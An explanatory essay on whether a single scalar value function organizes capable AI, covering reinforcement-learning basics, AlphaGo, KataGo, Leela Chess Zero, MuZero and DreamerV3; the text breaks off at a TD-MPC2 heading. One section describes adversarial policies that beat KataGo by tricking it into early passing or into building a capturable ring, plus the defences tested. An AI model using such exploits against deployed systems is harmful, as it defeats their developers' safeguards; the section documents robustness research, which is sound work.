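# Does a Single Scalar Value Function Work as an Organizing Principle for Capable AI?

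## What a value function is and the different jobs it can do

A value function is a rule that takes a situation and returns one number, an estimate of how much reward a system can expect to collect from then on. "Value" here means expected reward, not moral value. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical feedback and adjusts. Engineers have built some capable AI systems around a value function and others without one at their centre. Which design wins out matters for engineering, and also for safety because many arguments about dangerous AI concern machines that pursue one goal as hard as they can.

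Before every move, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo looks ahead at positions the game might reach and scores each with a single number, an estimate of how likely it is to win. Earlier Go programs had separate machinery for shape, local tactics and endgames, whereas AlphaGo had a single aim, to win as many games as possible. In a 2021 paper, presented in the lecture slides *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton use AlphaGo as an example for their hypothesis that every attribute of intelligence can serve to maximize one reward.

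The coding agent works differently. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, sets out the steps of the company's Codex agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The program puts together a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. A language model continues the text. If the continuation asks for a tool, say a command that lists the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This goes on until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request. No step in the loop computes how good the current state of the code is, and no step ranks possible commands by a score. (Something like a score could still exist inside the network. Bolin describes the loop around the model, not the model's internals.)

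Single numbers may matter for code as well as for Go. Developers commonly train language models on a numerical reward before anyone puts them in a loop, so a number may have shaped the coding agent during training even if the agent doesn't use it when it runs. Asking whether a system "has a value function" combines several questions, which a very small example can separate.

### A corridor with five squares

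Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the basic terms with a row of five squares. The rightmost square is the goal and the leftmost is a dead end, and reaching either one finishes the attempt. A robot starts on one of the three squares in between and can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step.

Those payments are the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onward, with later payments counted for less:

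$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot one move from the goal that walks straight there gets a return of 1. From two moves away, the same reward arrives one step later and counts for 0.9, and from three moves away it counts for 0.81.

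The discount factor changes what the robot has reason to do. With a factor of 0, only the square next to the goal has any value. With a factor of 1, the values give the robot no guidance in the middle square. Stepping left and stepping right both score 1, since the robot can always turn round and reach the goal eventually. Only a factor between 0 and 1 favours the short route. Murphy leaves the choice of factor to the designer, as with the reward.

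A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action, and the *value* of a square is the expected return from it under a particular policy. So 1, 0.9 and 0.81 are the values for a robot that always heads for the goal. In the same corridor, a robot that flips a coin at every step will sometimes wander into the dead end, and its values for those three squares are about 0.670, 0.378 and 0.170.

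The *advantage* of an action compares it with the policy's average. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $V(s)$ for the value of the situation. Then

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

On the middle square, the coin-flipping robot can expect 0.9 × 0.670 = 0.603 if it steps right. The square is worth 0.378, so stepping right has an advantage of 0.225 and stepping left has an advantage of −0.225. The two always average to zero because they are measured against what the robot can expect on average when it flips the coin.

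How would anyone find these values without running the robot thousands of times? The usual answer is the *Bellman equation*. In words: under the best policy, a situation is worth the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In symbols,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V^*(s') \big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the action, $s'$ is the next situation and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. For the middle square, stepping right gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stepping left gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the square is worth 0.9. For a fixed policy, such as the coin-flipper's, an average over the policy's actions takes the place of the maximum.

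The equation defines value in terms of value, but it has exactly one solution when the number of situations is finite and the discount factor is below 1. We can approach that solution by starting with zeros everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every square. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. In the corridor, the first sweep finds the correct value for the square beside the goal, the second for the middle square, and the third for the farthest square. The reward at the goal has then spread back to squares that give no reward themselves. Value functions are appealing mostly because they turn a distant outcome into a number available now.

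### Four numbers that people run together

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AGI will have learnt utility functions* complained that its author used several very different notions interchangeably, including an agent's value estimates and a utility function that describes the agent's choices. The complaint applies well beyond that post, so we need separate names for four kinds of number.

**Training reward** is the feedback itself, and a learning method can use it without estimating value. REINFORCE, for example, lets the robot finish an attempt and then makes the moves it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. The resulting policy does not need the reward to run.

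Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), builds a larger argument on this. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do so. They do not automatically make it want button presses, since it had no thoughts about the button for training to strengthen. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly. He contrasts them with value iteration, the repeated sweeping described above, which produces an agent that acts to maximize its value estimates and will travel across the world for a large enough reward. His essay contains no experiment, and a reply beneath it doubts the specific ways he expects trained policies to depart from reward-seeking, so his forecast of what trained agents will care about remains open. His underlying point about the mechanism, that training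 a system on a number does not make it compute or pursue that number afterwards, is much safer.

**Critic.** Whole-attempt returns are noisy because a good move gets a low score when the rest of the attempt goes badly by chance. A critic is a value function that engineers train alongside the policy, called the *actor*, to reduce this noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a course text, lists the best-known methods of this type and explains that the actor picks the actions and the critic evaluates them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 system by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole.

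After each step the critic's estimate meets a slightly better-informed one, and the gap between them is the prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Training uses the error both to correct the critic and to adjust the actor, according to whether the step turned out better or worse than expected. If the coin-flipping robot is on the middle square and its critic has learned the right values, a step to the right gives an error of 0 + 0.603 − 0.378 = 0.225. This is exactly the step's advantage, and training makes the step more likely.

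Now suppose the critic wrongly values the square next to the dead end at 0.9 instead of 0.170. A step left then produces an error of 0.432, and the actor learns to walk away from the goal until the critic improves. The first convergence proof for these methods with approximate critics, by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000, therefore required the critic to learn much faster than the actor.

**Run-time value estimate.** A finished system can also use a value function to choose what to do. If the corridor's squares are labelled 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the robot can compare the neighbouring squares and step towards the better one without a stored policy. To do this, it must know where each step leads. Storing a number for every action in every situation (the $Q$ above) removes that requirement but takes a bigger table. Chess or a kitchen presents too many situations for any table, so a learned network estimates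 the numbers and some procedure has to decide which situations to evaluate.

A **fitted utility function** is an observer's numerical description of an agent's preferences. In decision theory, preferences are *complete* if the agent can compare any two outcomes (a tie counts), and *transitive* if preferring x to y and y to z means preferring x to z. When both hold over a finite set of outcomes, an observer can assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Choices between sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities, so 3, 2, 1 describes a preference for squares near the goal just as well as 1, 0.9, 0.81 does. An *expected utility maximizer* meets the stricter condition of valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

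Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show how an observer can do the fitting for a language model. They describe two outcomes in words, for example "You receive a pet parrot", and require the model to answer only A or B. They repeat the question, also with the order swapped, and record how often each option wins. Then they suppose that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. How often the model picks x over y then depends on the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

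$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The cumulative normal distribution turns $z$ into the probability of choosing x. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the first about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and how well they fit measures how coherent the choices were.

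The match has to be good on choices that the observer did not use for fitting, because the bare existence of a utility function means very little. Any behaviour maximizes expected utility under *some* utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which reports this objection from the researcher Rohin Shah, gives the case of a creature that just twitches: some function ranks exactly those twitches highest. (Whether competent agents face pressure towards more meaningful coherence is a separate dispute.)

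### Why one can exist without the others

Each case can occur in the corridor. A REINFORCE learner uses a training reward but never estimates a value. An engineer who writes 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on the squares by hand has made a run-time value estimate without any training, and hand-written scoring rules do the same job in larger systems. A program whose entire code is "step right" contains no reward, critic or value estimate, yet an observer could fit a utility function to its behavior that ranks the goal highest. The critic is a partial exception because it forecasts reward and so needs some reward to learn from, but the finished robot can run without the critic or the reward.

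A good way to tell these cases apart is to delete the number and see whether the robot still works. A robot that steers by the pencilled values gets stuck if they are erased. A robot trained with a critic walks as before if the critic is deleted or the reward is switched off after training. A fitted utility function is not part of the robot, so there is nothing to delete.

It helps to ask which of the four numbers a real system has and what else it needs to work. The most informative evidence comes from engineers who removed such a number, added it back or split it into several, and reported what changed.

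In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on language models. They worked with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that includes a critic. Developers usually discard the critic after training and release only the policy. Liu and colleagues kept it and used it at run time to score unfinished sentences while searching through possible continuations. One task was to continue a gloomy opening cheerfully. For the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the policy alone favoured "bad" as the next word, and the search settled on "person". Across the test set, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points over sampling from the same policy. On the reverse task, continuing a cheerful opening gloomily, the gain was 26 points. Fluency and variety stayed about the same.

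So the value estimates that developers had been throwing away still held useful information, but they helped little without tree search. When Liu and colleagues had the policy write 50 complete continuations and used the same value model to pick the best, success rates rose barely or not at all. The search itself also had to be modified. Standard tree search gives each unexplored branch a starting value of zero, but this value model's estimates could run into the tens, which almost stopped the search from exploring. Liu and colleagues fixed this by starting each branch at its parent's value.

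The single number can also be split into several. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in which a policy has to maximize one value function while keeping several others, each with its own reward and discount, above fixed minimums. For example, a delivery robot could maximize parcels delivered while keeping its expected safety score above a minimum. The designer has to choose that minimum but doesn't have to specify how many parcels a collision is worth.

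## Go and chess programs that search with a value estimate

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo uses two neural networks to limit the search. The *policy network* gives every legal move a probability, which narrows the search to a few plausible moves. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search can stop after a few moves and score the position it has reached. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

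*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained the policy and value networks. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A second version then improved by playing earlier copies of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that this second version played against itself. DeepMind took only one position from each game, because a network trained on whole games memorised their results and judged new positions poorly.

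### How the search picks a move

*Monte Carlo tree search* joins the two networks. It grows a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, by repeating three steps:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score, then the reply with the highest selection score, and so on until the line reaches a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. Run the networks on the new position. The policy network supplies probabilities for its moves, and the value network supplies its score.
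3. Go back up the line. For each move on it, add one to the count of visits and update the average of all the scores found beyond that move.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end of the game, using a fast, crude policy for both sides, and averaged the result with the value network's score. An equal mix worked best, although AlphaGo beat all earlier Go programs with the value network alone. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and the human games, and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. AlphaZero applies the same design to chess and the Japanese game shogi. All three programs need the rules of the game to look ahead, whereas the later MuZero learns a substitute for them.

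Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give AlphaGo Zero's selection score for a move $a$ in a position $s$:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value the search has found after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of visits, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely visited.

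Suppose a position offers two moves, $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average value of 0.15. Their scores are

$$A:\; 0.20 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{10}{91} = 0.288 \qquad B:\; 0.15 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 0.332$$

The search visits B next, even though B has the lower average and probability, because B has had few visits. If the new position beyond B gets a value of 0.70, B's average rises to 0.20 and its score to 0.367, and the search visits B again. If the new position gets −0.40, B's average falls to 0.10 and its score to 0.267, and the search goes back to A.

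If time ran out just after the 0.70 evaluation, the program would still play A, because A has 90 visits and B has 11, even though their averages are now equal. One surprising evaluation can greatly shift an average over eleven visits, but B has to keep scoring well to overtake A in visits.

AlphaGo Zero's search also trains its network. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. The policy output learns to match each move's share of the search visits, and the value output learns to predict the winner. Better outputs make the next round of searches stronger, which produces better training data.

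Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The raw network, which plays the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. Search raised the rating to 5,185. Taken literally, the gap means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

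This comparison removes the value estimates and the look-ahead together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. A chess tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) separates them better. The paper reports ratings for AlphaZero of 1,777 using only its policy output, 1,992 using only its value output, and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the ratings were 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858. These chess ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings. In both programs, the value output alone plays better than the policy output alone, and search adds considerably more than the difference between them.

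### Maximizer or habit?

With unlimited time, such a program would choose moves by value alone, because the bonus for a move shrinks as the search visits it more often. Real searches stop well before that point, so the policy strongly influences which moves the program examines closely.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes an extreme case in which Leela searched 60 million positions of a famous chess puzzle without finding the forced checkmate. Leela's policy gave a probability of 15.8% to a capture and 7.4% to the check that begins the mate, and 92.5% of the search went to the capture and only 7.4% to the check. The value estimate also contributed, because the winning line sacrifices material and scores badly until the search reaches the checkmate.

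The policy that plays best alone is also not always the best one to use in search. AlphaGo's policy trained by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the policy trained to imitate humans, but AlphaGo as a whole was stronger when its search used the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

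The habit-following part and the maximizing part depend on each other. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned by copying the results of earlier searches, which were guided by value estimates. Its habits therefore come from past maximizing, which is why the raw network plays so well without using a value estimate. The complete program can fairly be described as a maximizer that mostly considers moves the policy favors, though the policy matters less the longer the program searches.

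### Adding to the single number

AlphaGo's value estimate is the same for a certain half-point win as for a certain fifty-point win. When AlphaGo was far ahead, giving away a few points didn't lower the estimate as long as the win stayed safe, so its endgame play often looked slack. This is correct play for the reward that DeepMind chose, but it is less useful to someone who wants to study good endgame moves or play a handicap game in which one side starts far ahead.

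KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds the score to the number for these reasons. In Wu (2020), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the search maximizes

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}}\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards a better margin than expected, but flattens out so that the search does not chase huge and unlikely gains. Because the final margin is uncertain, KataGo averages this second term over the range of margins that its network predicts.

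If KataGo predicts a 10-point win on a full 19 × 19 board, with $c_{\text{score}}$ at 0.4, winning by 15 instead is worth an extra 0.066. A win and a loss differ by at least 2, so KataGo should accept roughly 3 percentage points of extra risk of losing to gain those five points. Winning by 60 is worth an extra 0.31, less than five times as much for ten times as many extra points. The search still maximizes one number, but Wu set by hand how much points count in it relative to safety.

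Wu did not measure what the score term does to playing strength. The experiments covered a different addition, which concerns training. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board at the end. The penalty for wrong ownership predictions is

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if not and 0.5 if the players share it, and $\hat{o}$ is the network's prediction. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the bare result gives the network no clue about where the mistake was. The ownership penalty is largest in exactly that corner.

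To test this, Wu trained KataGo again for about two days without the ownership and score predictions. Its rating fell from 1,329 to 1,139, a gap at which the full version would win about three games in four. The full version also needed only about 60% as much training to reach 1,139. Wu removed five other components in separate runs, and none of these removals slowed training more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that KataGo never uses the ownership map to pick a move. Predicting ownership and score helped the network learn, even though the search still ranks moves by a single number.

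Draws are a further problem in chess. AlphaZero and early versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win, so a drawn position got the same score as one that each side wins half the time. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, Leela's networks have predicted win, draw and loss separately since July 2019. A sample output there gives 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss.

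When choosing a move, Leela combines the three predictions back into one number, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, according to *UniMaia* (2026). For the sample, this is 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114. But engineers can now change the formula without retraining the network. In an "Armageddon" game, where a draw counts as a loss for White, the same predictions give White 0.395 − 0.324 − 0.281 = −0.21.

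Leela's *contempt* setting adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities for the rating gap between the players, so that a complicated position can score better against a weak opponent than against a strong one. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* states that the setting does not change the policy and recommends searching at least 10,000 positions for it to take full effect. An engineer can change what the program maximizes with one line in a settings file, but the search needs time to override the policy's existing move preferences.

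Leela had a problem similar to AlphaGo's slack endgames. In a completely won position, many moves score almost the same, so the program could shuffle its pieces back and forth without finishing the game. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced an additional output that predicts how many moves remain. The search can use this prediction to prefer shorter wins and longer losses.

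### Picking the highest value without search

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program with no policy output and no tree search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move with the transformer and picks the highest. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search.

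The chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues is about as pure an example of choosing by one number as any capable program, and it shows the usual weakness of that method more clearly. The network sorts winning chances into 128 bins. When several moves fall into the top bin, its scores don't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and the program may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Some games it should have won could end as draws. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%.

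A program can play at this level without choosing moves by value. In the same tournament the transformer rated 2,299 and Leela's policy alone rated 2,292, a difference within the margin of error. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to predict the value of each move solved 83.3% of puzzles, against 65.7% for one trained to copy Stockfish's preferred move. Most of this gap came from the first network having far more training data, since each position gives a value for every legal move but only one preferred move. Ruoss and colleagues found this by giving both networks the same amount of data.

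### Do the networks look ahead internally?

A network that plays this well in a single pass may be looking ahead on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) argued that Leela's policy network does. Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network solves and tracked the third move of the solution, the player's move after the opponent's reply.

In one test, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the network's internal state for a single square from the altered position into the original. Copying the state for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In another test, they cut one internal link that carries information from that square to the first move's square, and the correct move became much less likely. They also trained a simple classifier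 to read the third move from the network's internal state. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found more links of this kind in the same network.

The dispute is now more about whether the look-ahead decides the move than whether it exists. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these failures, so the look-ahead was still working. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal state to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved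 71.7% of these puzzles.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar mistake by a different Leela network in one position. The network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for another move, and they traced this to excessive weight on defence. The evidence for look-ahead is also narrower than the phrase "internal search" suggests. It concerns future moves along one good line, and Jenner's three tests did not check whether the network assigns values to several lines and compares them.

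In 97.0% of Sandmann's puzzles, Leela's value output scored the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the policy chose. Given enough search, the full engine found the solutions because the value estimate corrected the policy's choice.

### When the value estimate is wrong

Search cannot correct the error this way when the value estimate itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

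Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's policy without search. The error came from the policy's learned move choices. A little search made the attack much less reliable, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

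Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. It exploits a deeper fault by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. More search helped only slowly, because most lines in the tree end before the capture and the same mistaken network scores the positions where they end. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting, and 72% when it searched 10 million.

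The attacker loses to human amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to copy. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The updated program beat the attacker almost every time, but no longer did so after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer to check whether the fault came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches.

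| Version under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
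| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Every attacker in the table uses some variant of the ring. The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round defender, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, KataGo kept failing on new versions of the ring after training on many examples, whereas a human beginner can learn to avoid it from a short explanation.

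Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely reaches positions that neither copy would steer towards, so training does little to correct its value estimate in those positions. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or developing attacks that need less compute so that a defender can train against many more of them.

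## Learning agents that plan inside a learned model

AlphaZero looks ahead using the rules of its game, but nobody can write down such rules for what happens in a kitchen. *Model-based reinforcement learning* instead uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the results of an action. The agent can then use these predictions to plan or practise.

The designer has to decide what the model should predict. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the reward, value and policy that its search uses. DreamerV3, also from DeepMind, mainly predicts what the agent will see. The value function therefore has much more influence on what MuZero represents than on what DreamerV3 represents.

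### MuZero: predicting only what the search needs

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions. The *representation function* turns the latest observations into a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. Training repeats four steps:

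1. Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search like AlphaZero's through hidden states, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games.
2. It samples an action in proportion to the search visits, receives the real reward and stores the result.
3. The training program picks a stretch of stored play, encodes its opening observation and feeds the next five actions through the dynamics function.
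4. At each step it compares the predictions with what the play and the search produced, and adjusts all three functions together.

The loss to minimize is

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\big[\ell^r(u_k,r_k)+\ell^v(z_k,v_k)+\ell^p(\pi_k,p_k)\big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in the brackets penalize errors in reward, value and policy. The targets, listed first in each pair, are the real reward $u_k$, the value target $z_k$ and the share of search visits each action received, $\pi_k$. In a board game, $z_k$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's value estimate for the situation reached after those steps. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

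No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the real next screen. If a cloud drifts across the background of an Atari game and never affects the score, training doesn't push MuZero to represent it, so two screens that differ only in the cloud can share a hidden state.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's performance at Go without being given the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where a human tester gets 100%. R2D2, the best earlier agent, used no world model and reached 1,921%. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

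Search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero even when both searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping beyond about 100 simulations, and the policy played well on its own. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the Atari model is less accurate.

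They also retrained the network on the game Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that learns action values directly, without search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Because the loss, the network's outputs and the use of search all changed at once, the result is better evidence for the whole method than for any one part.

### DreamerV3: predicting the world, then practising in it

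DreamerV3 trains three networks concurrently while it interacts with its environment: a world model, a critic and an actor (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

**The world model** learns from stored experience. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a memory carries information from earlier steps. From the memory alone, a predictor guesses the next code before the encoder has processed the next image. Other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder tries to redraw the image. The loss is

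$$L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ penalizes errors in the redrawn image, the reward and the continuation. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the predictor to match the encoder's codes, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch off $L_{\text{dyn}}$ and $L_{\text{rep}}$ whenever they are already small, so that training then reduces only $L_{\text{pred}}$, which requires informative codes.

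**The critic** learns from imagined play. Starting from a stored situation, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts what follows for 16 steps, entirely in codes and without drawing any images. The critic's training target mixes its own next estimate with the return from further along the imagined sequence. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

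where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $z_{t+1}$ the next imagined state. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.997, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the predicted reward is 0. If the critic values the next state at 0.5 but the rest of the sequence gives a return of 0.8, the target is 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.78. At the end of the 16 steps, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would have come later.

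**The actor** learns from the same sequences by minimizing

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t\Big[\frac{R_t - V(z_t)}{\max(1,S)}\,\log\pi(a_t\mid z_t) + \eta\,H\Big]$$

$R_t - V(z_t)$ estimates the advantage. If the critic had valued the current state at 0.6, the action above would have an advantage of 0.18, and training would make it more likely. $S$ is the typical spread of returns, and scaling by it lets the same settings work for games with scores in the thousands and games with scores below 1. $H$ measures how varied the actor's choices are, and including it with a small weight $\eta$ keeps the actor exploring.

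When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor and doesn't look ahead. It uses imagined futures only during training, to improve the policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as moving the computation for planning into training.

### One recipe, 150 tasks and a diamond

An expert usually has to retune a reinforcement learning algorithm for each new problem. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with identical settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It beat PPO, the common method mentioned earlier, in every domain and matched or beat most of the specialized algorithms they compared it with. On Atari, it beat MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. The team still had to train a new network from scratch for each task.

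The best-known test is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. Ten copies of DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps each, about 100 days of game time, and all ten found diamonds. None of the other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues trained found any. DreamerV3 learned without human recordings and trained on a single graphics processor for nine days.

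Intermediate rewards helped the agent. It received +1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond, with small adjustments for health. These milestones matter because future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 16 steps away counts for 95% of its original value, but one 5,000 steps away, or about four minutes, counts for less than a millionth. At the start of a game, the diamond therefore contributes almost nothing to the value estimate, which mostly reflects the next few items.

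Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, and they estimated the chance of an untrained agent doing this by accident at about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

The DreamerV3 experiment that is most informative about the role of the single number covers 14 tasks. One version stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping the world model's internal representations, and another stopped the image reconstruction from doing so. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction. This is plausible because each Minecraft image contains 12,288 numbers to predict, while the reward is one number and usually zero. But both versions still used reward to train the actor and the critic. DreamerV3 therefore learned most of what it knew about its world by reconstructing images, and used reward to learn how to act on that knowledge.

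### TD-MPC2: a short plan with a value at the end

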